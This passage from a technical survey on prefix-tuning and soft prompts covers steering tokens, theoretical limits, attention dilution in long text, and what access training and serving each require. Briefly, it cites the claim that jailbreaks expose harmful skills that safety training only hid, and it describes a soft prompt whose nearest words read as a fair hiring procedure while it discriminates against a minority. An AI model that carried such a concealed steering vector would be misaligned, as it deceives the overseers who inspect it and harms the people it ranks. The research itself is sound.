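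| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 / 54.0 | 76.9 / 59.5 | 76.3 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 61.4 | 75.2 / 68.0 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 66.7 / 33.8 | 69.3 / 33.9 | 74.9 / 43.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 67.8 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 39.5 | 76.3 / 52.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 / 32.5 | 53.2 / 35.5 | 53.5 / 37.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8 / 30.9 | 56.9 / 28.4 | 60.9 / 37.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 39.9 / 21.1 | 37.4 / 18.8 | 49.5 / 26.7 |

The advantage of steering tokens alone is mostly limited to the Qwen models. On the other five models, they scored between 2.5 points worse and 3.0 points better. A token that replaces an instruction therefore usually gives about the same control, as expected from training it to imitate the instruction's effect.

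The consistent gain came from using trained vectors and written instructions together, which beat instructions alone on every model, by 0.3 to 9.6 points on pairs and 2.4 to 12.7 points on triples. The reason is less certain, because the combined version in effect gives the model each requirement twice, and Radevski and colleagues did not compare it with a prompt that repeats the written instructions. Repeating them might produce some of the gain without any trained vectors.

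Steering tokens were also more sensitive to order when there were more than two. Tokens at the input layer have positions and can attend to the tokens before them, unlike the fixed keys and values of a prefix. For triples on Qwen3-8B, the best and worst orders differed by 25.5 points on average, compared with 18.1 for instructions. The effect of token order grew to 60 points when Radevski and colleagues added a fourth requirement, an answer in JSON, on Qwen3-14B. In that test, tokens alone scored 53.5%, instructions 64.4% and both together 67.5%.

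All these behaviors are constraints that a program can check, such as word counts and languages. Radevski and colleagues expect steering tokens to work for tone and style too, but they did not test this. A negative review about business may be harder to control, because sentiment and topic both influence the choice of content words, while a sentence can be in French and under 50 words without either requirement affecting what it is about. Separately trained prefixes also interfered most with sentiment.

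## 2023 to 2025: what a prefix cannot do, and why control fades in long text

Trained vectors can steer a model toward French, short answers or positive reviews, but the model could already write all of these. Researchers have asked whether a prefix can make a model do something new. The formula for a prefix inside an attention head gives part of the answer. It also predicts that a prefix of fixed length tends to lose influence as the text grows.

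### Attention within one layer

In that formula, the prefix takes a share $\lambda_t$ of the head's attention at position $t$ and leaves the rest for the text. The weight of each text position $j$ therefore changes from $w_{tj}$ to

$$w'_{tj}=(1-\lambda_t)\,w_{tj}$$

A prefix reduces a head's attention to every text position by the same factor. Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Fine-tuning can change these relative weights because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

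Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, conclude that a prefix can push the output of its own layer only in certain directions. A prefix with one position has a single direction, and a longer prefix has more because different queries can draw on different positions. In the trained prefixes examined in the paper, however, the attention heads weighted the prefix positions almost identically for every input, so most of the extra directions went unused. Petrov and colleagues suspect that each trained vector has to both attract attention and set the direction, and that these two functions conflict. This conflict would apply less to the original version in *Prefix-Tuning*, which stores keys and values separately.

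### Which tasks a prefix can learn

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers they trained on digit sequences. One, with a single layer and one head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a one-position prefix for the same task gave 0%. The head had learned to give most attention to the smallest remaining digits, and the prefix could not reverse that.

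Another model had one layer with four heads and learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit, and adding 2 to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%. The model already had the attention patterns for all four tasks, and the prefix only had to select one.

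A prefix could also combine skills. Petrov and colleagues trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks, and with a ten-position prefix it learned to sort the digits and then add 1 to each, with 93% accuracy. But it scored only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, so that 2, 5, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2. A transformer needs only two layers and two heads for this counting task, but none of the four training tasks had required the model to find equal digits.

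In a four-layer model, a small LoRA adapter learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so a shortage of trainable parameters does not explain the failure.

Controlling an attribute is more like selecting one of the four known tasks than learning to count. GPT-2 could already write positive and negative reviews, which probably helps explain why Qian and colleagues needed only 24 examples per attribute. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence about which of its pretraining tasks the model has been given, and find that some target tasks require changes to the weights.

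Petrov and colleagues also conclude that if prompts can only bring out existing skills, a prompt that makes a model misbehave shows that safety training had hidden a harmful skill without removing it. This conclusion depends on the limits holding in large models, a question they leave open because they mostly tested toy problems.

### How depth loosens the limit

A prefix cannot redirect attention in its own layer, but it can do so in the next one, because it changes the vectors from which that layer computes its queries and keys. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix, and $v$ the value vector of a one-position prefix. If we leave out everything between the two attention blocks, the next layer's score for positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

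$$\bigl(\lambda_i v+(1-\lambda_i)t_i\bigr)^{\top}H\,\bigl(\lambda_j v+(1-\lambda_j)t_j\bigr)$$

where $H$ combines the frozen query and key matrices. Suppose that all these quantities are single numbers and $H$ is 1. A position with an output of 1 then gives scores of 2 and 3 to two positions with outputs of 2 and 3, so it favors the latter. Now add a prefix with a value of 10 that takes half of the attention at the position with output 2 and almost none elsewhere. That output becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the scores are now about 6 and 3, which reverses the order.

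Some of the limit remains. When the formula is multiplied out, only one of its four terms, $(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$, depends on the text at both positions, and it still contains the original $H$. The prefix can make a position more prominent based on its content, but it cannot give this layer a new rule for matching two positions, such as finding equal digits. Fine-tuning can add such a rule because it changes $H$.

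*PrefixMemory-Tuning* confirmed that prefixes change attention in large models, showing that a trained prefix clearly altered how the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat spread attention over the real tokens. A 32-position prefix also changed the internal representations of Qwen2.5-3B more than LoRA did. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the prefix scored 0.82 and LoRA 0.998.

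Prefixes still did worse than LoRA, so an inability to change attention does not fully explain their poor results in large models. After training on one example per answer category, LLaMA2 scored 21.3% on questions about dates with a prefix and 67.4% with LoRA, while Qwen scored 52.0% with a prefix and 61.4% with LoRA. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite ranking on difficult science questions, so the gap probably depends on the task and the training setup.

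### Proofs that a prefix can produce any behavior

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for any permitted error and any limit on how steeply functions may change, there is one transformer that can approximate all functions within that limit, given a suitable soft prompt for each.

The proof constructs a transformer for this purpose. Suppose inputs and outputs are single numbers rounded to four levels, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible functions. The soft prompt contains the index of one function, and the transformer looks up that function's output for the given input.

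Petrov and colleagues built a similar transformer in which a single virtual token holds the whole lookup table. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign an output token to each input token. One virtual token can select any of the 27, but one real token can select only three. Ordinary models can also use some of this extra capacity. Prompting LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, produced 24,426 different completions. Varying one virtual token instead produced 46,812 different ten-token sequences in a search that was not exhaustive.

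Wang and colleagues also proved limits for transformers not designed for prompting. For a single layer under mild conditions, they constructed two training examples such that no soft prompt, however long, can fit both. The examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. Since the token has the same query in both, the soft prompt pushes its output in the same direction each time. In their experiments, lengthening the soft prompt eventually stopped reducing the error, while LoRA fitted the examples almost perfectly.

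For deeper models, Wang and colleagues proved that no soft prompt can make two different inputs produce exactly the same output, provided that any change in the input to an attention or feed-forward block causes a smaller change in that block's output. Soft prompts with large enough values can break this condition. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, its magnitude kept growing until the loss leveled off, which is consistent with the prompt breaking the condition but does not prove it.

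A later theorem requires much less of the transformer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, obtained a similar result for one attention layer with random weights. Their construction makes attention work like a standard statistical method that estimates a function from examples:

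$$f(x)\approx\frac{\sum_p K(x,x_p)\,y_p}{\sum_p K(x,x_p)}$$

Each virtual token $p$ stores a sample input $x_p$ and the correct output $y_p$. The weight $K$ increases as the input $x$ gets closer to $x_p$. To square a number, for example, a soft prompt could store the outputs 0, 1 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If the input is 1 and these outputs get weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. More samples, placed closer together, would bring the result nearer to the correct answer of 1.

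This is compatible with the limit on a single layer. The head reads the answer from the trained vectors and never has to change how it divides attention among the text tokens. A long enough prefix can therefore suffice when the output depends on one token. When the output depends on how several tokens relate, information also has to move between positions, which takes depth. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), the 2024 construction needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence length.

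The prefix may need to be extremely long. A simple table with ten samples per dimension needs 10 positions for an input of one number, 1,000 for three numbers and a million for six, and an embedding in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers. Real inputs usually vary in far fewer independent ways, and Hsu and Lai show that the error depends on this smaller number. But they also find a trade-off among the length of the soft prompt, the size of its numbers and the width of the model.

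The theorems also establish little about any particular pretrained model. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that earlier proofs used artificial transformers with weights chosen to make prompting work. Some weights make universality impossible. Petrov and colleagues note that if a feed-forward block erases all information about the input, no prefix can restore it. Even when a suitable prefix exists, training may not find it, as the lower scores of very long prefixes suggest. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the theorems for steering an existing model.

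### Why control fades as the text grows

Most tests of attribute control use texts of 20 to 50 tokens. In longer texts, attention is spread over many more positions, so the prefix receives less of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this attention dilution in *LaPA²*.

Let $l_{\text{pre}}$ be the length of the prefix and $l$ the total length, including the prefix, the prompt and the generated text. If every position has the same attention score, each gets an equal share, so the prefix's share is

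$$\lambda=\frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

A ten-position prefix gets 10% of the attention at a total length of 100 and 2% at a length of 500.

Real scores are not equal, but dilution follows from a weaker condition. Take the average exponentiated score of the prefix positions and divide it by that of all other positions. If this ratio never exceeds some constant $C$, then

$$\lambda\le\frac{C\,l_{\text{pre}}}{C\,l_{\text{pre}}+(l-l_{\text{pre}})}$$

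With $C=10$, a ten-position prefix can receive at most 53% of the attention at length 100, 17% at length 500, and 2% at length 5,000. A prefix that attracts a lot of attention therefore delays dilution but does not prevent it. Yang and colleagues measured attention in GPT-2 medium and found that the prefix's share fell close to the predicted curve.

To find out whether control fell too, they split texts in half and classified each half separately. They used Air-Decoding, which adjusts next-token probabilities much as GeDi does but gets its attribute predictions by running the model with different prefixes. The table gives attribute relevance in percent:

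| Length of output | Sentiment, first half | Sentiment, second half | Topic, first half | Topic, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 94.33 | 91.83 | 93.45 | 86.05 |
| 512 tokens | 92.47 | 74.93 | 88.23 | 74.90 |

Most of the loss occurred late in the text. Control faded both in the sentiment tests, which used written phrases such as "Very positive:", and in the topic tests, which used trained prefixes of 20 positions.

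But dilution did not always weaken control. With an ordinary trained prefix, topic relevance was 70.8% for texts of 64 tokens and 70.3% for texts of 512. The text itself may have helped maintain the topic, since several sentences about sport make another one more likely. With contrastive prefixes, relevance fell from 88.7% to 69.2% over the same lengths.

### Restoring the prefix's share

Yang and colleagues counteract dilution by adding a bonus to the attention score $z_i$ of every prefix position:

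$$z'_i=z_i+\alpha\log\frac{l}{l_{\text{pre}}}$$

This multiplies each exponentiated prefix score by $(l/l_{\text{pre}})^{\alpha}$, so the bonus grows with the text. For a ten-position prefix at length 500, the ratio of the lengths is 50. With an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.5, the multiplier is $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. If the original scores are equal, the new share is

$$\frac{7.07\times 10}{7.07\times 10+490}\approx 12.6\%$$

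instead of 2%. At length 100, the correction raises the share from 10% to 26%. The share therefore still falls as the text grows, but only by about half between these lengths, instead of by four-fifths. With an exponent of 1, it would approach 50% in very long texts, and with a larger exponent it would approach 100%.

The correction needs no training. On GPT-2 medium with an exponent of 0.5, it raised accuracy in 29 of 30 combinations of method, task and length. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the correction:

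| Method | Sentiment, 64 tokens | Sentiment, 512 tokens | Topic, 64 tokens | Topic, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefix | 67.5 → 72.5 | 64.6 → 73.3 | 70.8 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.2 |
| Contrastive prefix | 83.7 → 85.7 | 79.1 → 82.7 | 88.7 → 90.2 | 69.2 → 73.9 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.1 → 97.7 | 89.1 → 94.3 | 96.2 → 96.5 | 81.2 → 84.1 |

The gains were mostly larger at 512 tokens, as expected if dilution were part of the problem. But much of the fading remained. Contrastive topic prefixes lost almost 20 points between 64 and 512 tokens without the correction and 16 with it.

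The table's results for Air-Decoding also include a second adjustment, which strengthens attention to the user's prompt when the model runs without a prefix. At 256 tokens, correcting the prefix alone raised sentiment accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4%, and adding the prompt adjustment raised it to 98.1%. Reversing the dilution of the prefix therefore accounted for less than half of the gain.

It is also unclear how much the bonus needs to grow with the text. For the ordinary written prefix at 256 tokens, a constant bonus gave higher accuracy than a growing one (79.1% versus 76.9%) but also higher perplexity. For Air-Decoding, the growing bonus did better.

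Stronger control usually made the text less fluent by automatic measures. In the sentiment tests at 512 tokens, perplexity rose by about half, for example from 21.7 to 33.7 with Air-Decoding. With the ordinary topic prefix, perplexity fell from 12.5 to 9.2, but the share of distinct three-word sequences dropped from 56% to 37%, so the text was more repetitive. Human judges noticed little difference in fluency and rated attribute relevance about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale.

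Yang and colleagues also tested whether the correction helped models avoid toxic text, using two LLaMA-2 models and Pythia, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All three steering methods used written instructions. The correction lowered average toxicity in every test, by up to 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, even though control faded little without it. In eight of the nine combinations of model and method, uncorrected toxicity was about the same at 512 tokens as at 64, or slightly lower. The prompts were themselves toxic, and their share of attention also shrinks as the text grows, which may have offset the weaker instruction.

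No test went beyond 512 tokens, so it is uncertain how well the correction works for long documents. A longer prefix would also keep a larger share of the attention, but it would make the text worse. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, lengthening the prefix from 16 to 64 positions reduced the similarity between Qwen's representations and those of the base model from 0.88 to 0.80.

The method that *PrefixMemory-Tuning* proposes avoids the competition altogether. It replaces the prefix with a trained matrix $M$ and adds the result to the normal attention output:

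$$\text{output}=\text{attention over the text}+\phi(q)^{\top}M$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query $q$. The added term does not shrink as the text grows, because it is not part of the softmax. On the date questions, this method scored 71.2% with LLaMA2 and 76.6% with Qwen, higher than both prefix-tuning and LoRA. On LLaMA2, it also has about twice as many trained parameters as the 32-position prefix, so moving the term out of the softmax may not account for the whole gain.

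Both remedies change the attention calculation in every layer, so they require control of the code that runs the model. Someone who can only supply a prefix could still imitate a constant bonus by repeating the prefix's positions. The softmax counts each copy separately, so seven copies of a ten-position prefix followed by 490 text tokens receive 12.5% of the attention if all scores are equal.

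## From 2022: what a model must expose for a prefix to be trained and used

Repeating a prefix's positions helps only if the model accepts a prefix, and by 2022 many of the strongest models did not. Companies offered models such as GPT-3 as services that took and returned text, and kept the weights private for commercial reasons and to limit misuse. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* that all earlier methods learned soft prompts through backpropagation (the backward calculation of gradients), which these services did not offer.

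Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, added that customers could not use a soft prompt with GPT-3 even if they found one without gradients, because the interface accepted only tokens. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation for Black-box Language Models via Score-based Progressive Editor*, wrote that most existing methods for attribute control need the model's parameters, so they work only partly or not at all when those parameters are hidden.

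All this was true of those services. But a service can meet the requirements for training a prefix without meeting those for using one, or the reverse.

### Gradients need weights and activations

Let $h^{\ell}$ be the output of layer $\ell$ in a model with $N$ layers, $z$ the logits, and $p$ one vector of a soft prompt. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $p$ as a product:

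$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h^{N}}\cdot\frac{\partial h^{N}}{\partial h^{N-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h^{2}}{\partial h^{1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h^{1}}{\partial p}$$

Computing the first factor requires the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the correct next token is its probability minus 1, and the entry for any other token is its probability. For example, if the model gives the correct token "is" a probability of 0.25, that token's entry is −0.75.

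The second factor comes from the matrix that turns the last layer's output into logits, which is part of the weights. The remaining factors depend on both weights and activations. A simple feed-forward block, for instance, adds $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)$ to its input $h$, so its factor is

$$I+W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\sigma'(W_1h)\bigr)\,W_1$$

Suppose all of these are single numbers, $W_1$ is 2, $W_2$ is 3, and $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With an input of 1, the factor is 1 + 3 × 1 × 2 = 7. With an input of −1, it is 1. Calculating the factor requires both the weights and the activation, which determines whether the factor is 7 or 1.

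A prefix has trained numbers at every layer, so part of its gradient has a shorter way to travel. Let $o_t$ be the output of an attention head at text position $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For a prefix position with key $k_p$ and value $v_p$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_p}=\sum_t w_{tp}\,g_t,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_p}=\sum_t w_{tp}\,\bigl(g_t\cdot(v_p-o_t)\bigr)\frac{q_t}{\sqrt d}$$

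where $w_{tp}$ is the attention that position $t$ gives to the prefix position. In the earlier example of a single head, the prefix had a value of 10 and took 58% of the attention, and the output was about 7. Raising the value by 0.1 would raise the output by about 0.058. If the query is 1 and $d$ is 1, raising the key by 0.1 would raise it by about 0.17. The attention weights and queries are activations, and $g_t$ contains the weights of everything between this head and the loss.

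The computer also has to keep the activations in memory until the backward calculation reaches them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. The soft prompts averaged only 7,168 numbers, but training them did not reduce memory use proportionally, because the frozen model's activations took up most of the memory. Anyone who trains a soft prompt this way therefore needs hardware that can run the whole model and store its activations.

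### The loss needs the probability of a given text

The training objective also requires the probability of a given training text, which a text-only service does not return. To train a positive prefix, the software has to know how likely the model was to write an existing positive review, but the service returns only new text.

In principle, a user could estimate the probability of a review by sampling. But if a review has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, the model would write it about once in a trillion attempts. Estimating it token by token is more realistic, if the service will continue the opening words of the review. With 100 samples per token, one review takes 2,000 requests. The estimate will still often fail, because a token with a probability of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

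Score access does not always solve this. Ordinary prefix-tuning for attribute control requires a probability for every token of every training text, but some interfaces might return probabilities only for the text they have just generated, or only for the few most likely tokens, which may not include the next word of the training text. Classification requires much less. Sun and colleagues put a gap after each film review ("It was …") and compared the model's scores for "great" and "bad" in that gap.

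A user with vector-input access and a measurable loss could also find good vectors without backpropagation. One way is to change one number at a time and measure how the loss changes. The five-token soft prompt for T5-XXL has 20,480 numbers, so estimating a single gradient this way would take 20,481 runs of the model. Practical gradient-free search methods need far fewer runs because they do not vary every number separately.

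A provider could also run the backward calculation and return only the gradient for the soft prompt. Diao and colleagues object that sending gradients to users would be expensive. That is true of the gradient for all the weights of T5-XXL, which would take up 44 gigabytes per training step at 32 bits per number, but the gradient for the five-token soft prompt would take up only 82 kilobytes. The person with the training data therefore needs the soft prompt's gradient, but not access to the weights.

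### Use needs an entrance for vectors

After training, using a soft prompt requires only forward passes, without gradients or the probability of a given text. However, a text interface lets the user supply only the embeddings of real tokens, and a trained vector is almost never one of them. A soft prompt therefore needs vector-input access, meaning an interface that accepts vectors directly. Sun and colleagues assumed an interface that accepts vectors and returns logits. Their method needs no gradients, but it still requires more access than GPT-3's interface offered.

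An interface that accepts input embeddings is not enough for a prefix, because input embeddings cannot produce every possible set of keys and values. A prefix needs write access to the key-value cache at every layer. With either prompt tuning or prefix tuning, the server could store the vectors and load them when needed, so the user would not have to send them with every request.

The position where a model accepts soft prompts also matters. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compared six arrangements of image, soft prompt and text on nine object-detection datasets. On a scale from 0 to 100, soft prompts averaged 12.4 between the image and the text and 9.6 in front of both, compared with 8.9 for the model without a soft prompt. Each figure comes from single training runs, and scores varied by 20% to 28% between random seeds, so the exact difference is uncertain. But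 an interface that accepts vectors only at the start could lose much of the benefit.

A provider that already runs the model needs few extra resources to serve soft prompts. Lester and colleagues note that one frozen model can process requests for different tasks in the same batch, each with its own soft prompt. They also trained five soft prompts for each SuperGLUE task and combined their answers by vote. This scored 91.3, compared with 90.5 for the average single soft prompt. Doing the same with five fully tuned models would have required five copies of T5-XXL, at 42 gigabytes each.

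Training the vectors also requires knowing the model's dimensions, which a provider could publish without revealing any weights. Keeping the weights the same is a more demanding condition, because vectors trained on one model rarely work well on another.

### Moving vectors to another model

A soft prompt can be fed into any model with the same embedding length. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) transferred soft prompts between several models whose embeddings all have 768 numbers and found that the prompts "generalize extremely poorly". The exception was transfer between a large model and a smaller one distilled from it, probably because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's.

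Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a small network, called a projector, to convert soft prompts from one model to another. The source was RoBERTa-large, which has 330 million parameters, and the target was T5-XXL. They trained one projector on sentiment in laptop reviews and another on MNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy on T5-XXL in percent:

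| Test task | Random vectors | Laptop projector | MNLI projector | Soft prompt trained on T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 19.8 | 80.3 | 19.8 | 76.6 |
| Restaurant reviews | 17.0 | 85.7 | 17.0 | 88.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 49.7 | 82.9 | 49.7 | 96.5 |
| MNLI | 31.8 | 32.4 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| SNLI (similar to MNLI) | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 93.4 |

Each projector worked on tasks like the one it was trained on but did little or no better than random vectors on others. A developer could train one sentiment projector and reuse it for other kinds of reviews. But this does not help with a hidden model, because Su and colleagues trained the projectors with gradients from T5-XXL. They also tried matching the converted vectors to soft prompts already trained on T5-XXL, which worked for the training task but did no better than chance on the rest.

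Soft prompts can have much the same effect on a model even when their vectors are very different. With the MNLI projector, converted prompts worked on MNLI, although their average cosine similarity to prompts trained directly on T5-XXL was only 2.7%. The similarity was higher, at 4.1%, on unrelated tasks, where the projector failed. The overlap in activated neurons was a better guide to whether converted prompts worked, at 70.7% on MNLI and 53.4% on unrelated tasks.

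*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) converts soft prompts for use with a target model without training on that model. The conversion goes through a relative space, which describes a vector by its similarity to reference points instead of by its coordinates. It still requires the target model's embeddings, so text-only access would not be enough.

Users of a service are more likely to face an update to the same family of models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Averaged over 20 detection datasets, the newer model scored 9.9 without a soft prompt and 10.7 with one. The same soft prompts had scored 14.7 on their original model, though that figure is somewhat inflated because their position was chosen using the test data. On the newer model, they improved results on 13 datasets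 by an average of 2.9 points and worsened them on seven by an average of 3.1. A soft prompt can therefore be worse than none after an update, so a customer who relies on one needs the provider to keep the old version running.

### Replacing each vector with its nearest word

Text interfaces accept words, so a user could try replacing each trained vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it. This would produce a hard prompt that works with text-only access and can be transferred freely between models.

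Lester and colleagues looked up these nearest tokens for their soft prompts. The five tokens closest to a single vector usually had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors showed no such pattern. Vectors that started as the embedding of a possible answer often still had that answer among their nearest tokens after training. For BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, words like "science" and "technology" were common. The individual vectors were therefore related to the task, but the sequences of nearest words made little sense as instructions.

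Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can even be completely unrelated to what a soft prompt does. They chose a target text and added a penalty to the usual loss $\ell$ for moving away from it:

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E\rVert^2}{n}$$

Here $P$ is the soft prompt, $E$ holds the embeddings of the target text's $n$ tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used GPT-2 large, five classification tasks and 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks. Half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences and pieces of code.

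One soft prompt classified news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from "Fact 1 and Fact 2". For film-review sentiment, accuracy averaged 91.9% with the penalty, compared with 92.4% without it, and the penalized prompts' nearest words overlapped with the target text by 98%. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether or not the target text correctly described the task.

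Khashabi and colleagues say this happens because many vectors share the same nearest word. If "good" is at 1 and "bad" at 3 on a line, every point below 2 is nearest to "good". The layers above can turn small differences between those points into large differences in output. The effect was stronger in larger models. Accuracy fell by only 0.2% with the largest GPT-2, compared with 1.2% with the smallest.

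Their experiment shows that such soft prompts exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because they started each search at the target text and penalized moving away from it. Even so, a provider that accepts vectors from customers cannot check them by reading the nearest words. Khashabi and colleagues describe a soft prompt for ranking job applications that discriminates against a minority while its nearest words describe a fair procedure.

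Direct tests mostly found that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words destroys its effect. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, BERT, an early Google model, recalled facts with 48.26% accuracy using soft prompts and 1.21% using their nearest words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also says that the nearest words lose the entire performance gain.

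Patel and colleagues then tried a training method that calculates the gradient at the nearest words but applies it to the continuous vectors. On BoolQ with a small T5 model, this scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. This comparison is weak evidence because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model could get either score by always answering "yes" or always answering "no".

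They also searched for text prompts directly, which avoids the replacement step. A five-word prompt beginning "Role Owner Media" classified film reviews with 81% accuracy. When they also rewarded lower perplexity in the search, accuracy fell to 71%, and the words still had no clear connection to reviews. A hard prompt can therefore work without being readable, but a user has to search for it among real tokens and can't get it by replacing a soft prompt's vectors with the nearest tokens.

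*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports the opposite, that the nearest tokens kept most of the improvement. This is puzzling because the nearest token was usually the space character that training started from, which was supposed to leave the model's behavior unchanged. The soft prompts also had only one to three vectors, so the finding may not apply to longer ones.

### Translating a soft prompt into an instruction

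A less direct approach is to describe in words what the whole soft prompt does. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write these descriptions. They trained soft prompts for several hundred language tasks, then trained the general version of this model to produce each task's written description from its soft prompt. On unseen tasks, its descriptions retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

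Some of the descriptions mixed the right information with irrelevant words. For example, a second version of the translator, trained only on classification, described a soft prompt that sorts news by topic. It correctly listed "technology, business, sports, world" but then added "contracts, agreements, deals". The method also still needs gradients, because it starts from soft prompts trained on an open model.

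*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had the model describe objects in the training images while the soft prompt was active, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. The model scored 12.5 on object detection with this instruction and 10.8 with only the object names. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so most of the gain came from asking for descriptions and only 0.3 points from the soft prompt.

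### Who needs white-box access

The table lists what each method requires from the base model, assuming that training uses gradients where the method has any:

| Method | To train | To use |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | Probabilities of the training texts and gradients for the keys and values at every layer | Write access to the key-value cache at every layer |
| Prompt tuning | Probabilities of the training texts and gradients for the input vectors | Vector-input access |
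| Weight fine-tuning | Gradients for the weights, and permission to change them | Text-only access to the changed model |
| Activation steering | Activations with and without the desired behavior | Write access to activations during generation |
| Probability reweighting (GeDi) | Only the tokenizer, because the trained model is a separate one | Score access for every new token |
| Written prompts | No training | Text-only access |

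The claim that prefix methods need full white-box access leaves out who needs it. Three parties can be involved:

- **Whoever trains the vectors** needs full white-box access if they run backpropagation themselves. They have to read weights and activations, compute gradients and insert the vectors into the running model. If someone else runs it for them, they need to supply only the training data.
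- **Whoever serves the model** has the weights anyway and must be able to insert the vectors, but never has to compute a gradient.
- **Whoever sends requests** needs only text-only access if the server has already stored the vectors. To supply their own, they need vector-input access for a soft prompt, or a way to upload keys and values for a prefix.

Therefore, only the party that runs backpropagation needs full white-box access. A researcher with an open model fills all three roles, so the difference is easy to miss.

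By 2022, GPT-3 customers could already upload labelled examples, have OpenAI fine-tune the model on them, and then send ordinary text to the tuned model. Diao and colleagues therefore class the service as black-box. Customers could pay to have the weights changed without having access to them, but they could not use prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged. Diao and colleagues objected to the service on privacy grounds, because customers had to give OpenAI their training data and trust it to keep both the data and the tuned model safe.

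## 2022 to 2025: searching for soft prompts without gradients

If people outside the provider could find good soft prompts without backpropagation, they would not need white-box access. Black-Box Tuning (Sun et al., 2022) finds them by trying candidates and comparing their losses. With 16 labelled examples per class, it classified text more accurately on average than gradient-based prompt tuning. This is the strongest evidence that training does not require gradients, but nearly all of that evidence comes from classification, and the method still needs an interface that accepts vectors.

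### Reducing 51,200 numbers to 500

Sun and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a model that fills gaps in text, with a soft prompt of 50 virtual tokens. At 1,024 numbers per token, the soft prompt has 51,200 numbers, far too many for most gradient-free methods. The software therefore searches over only 500 variables, $z$, and converts them into a soft prompt:

$$p=p_0+Az$$

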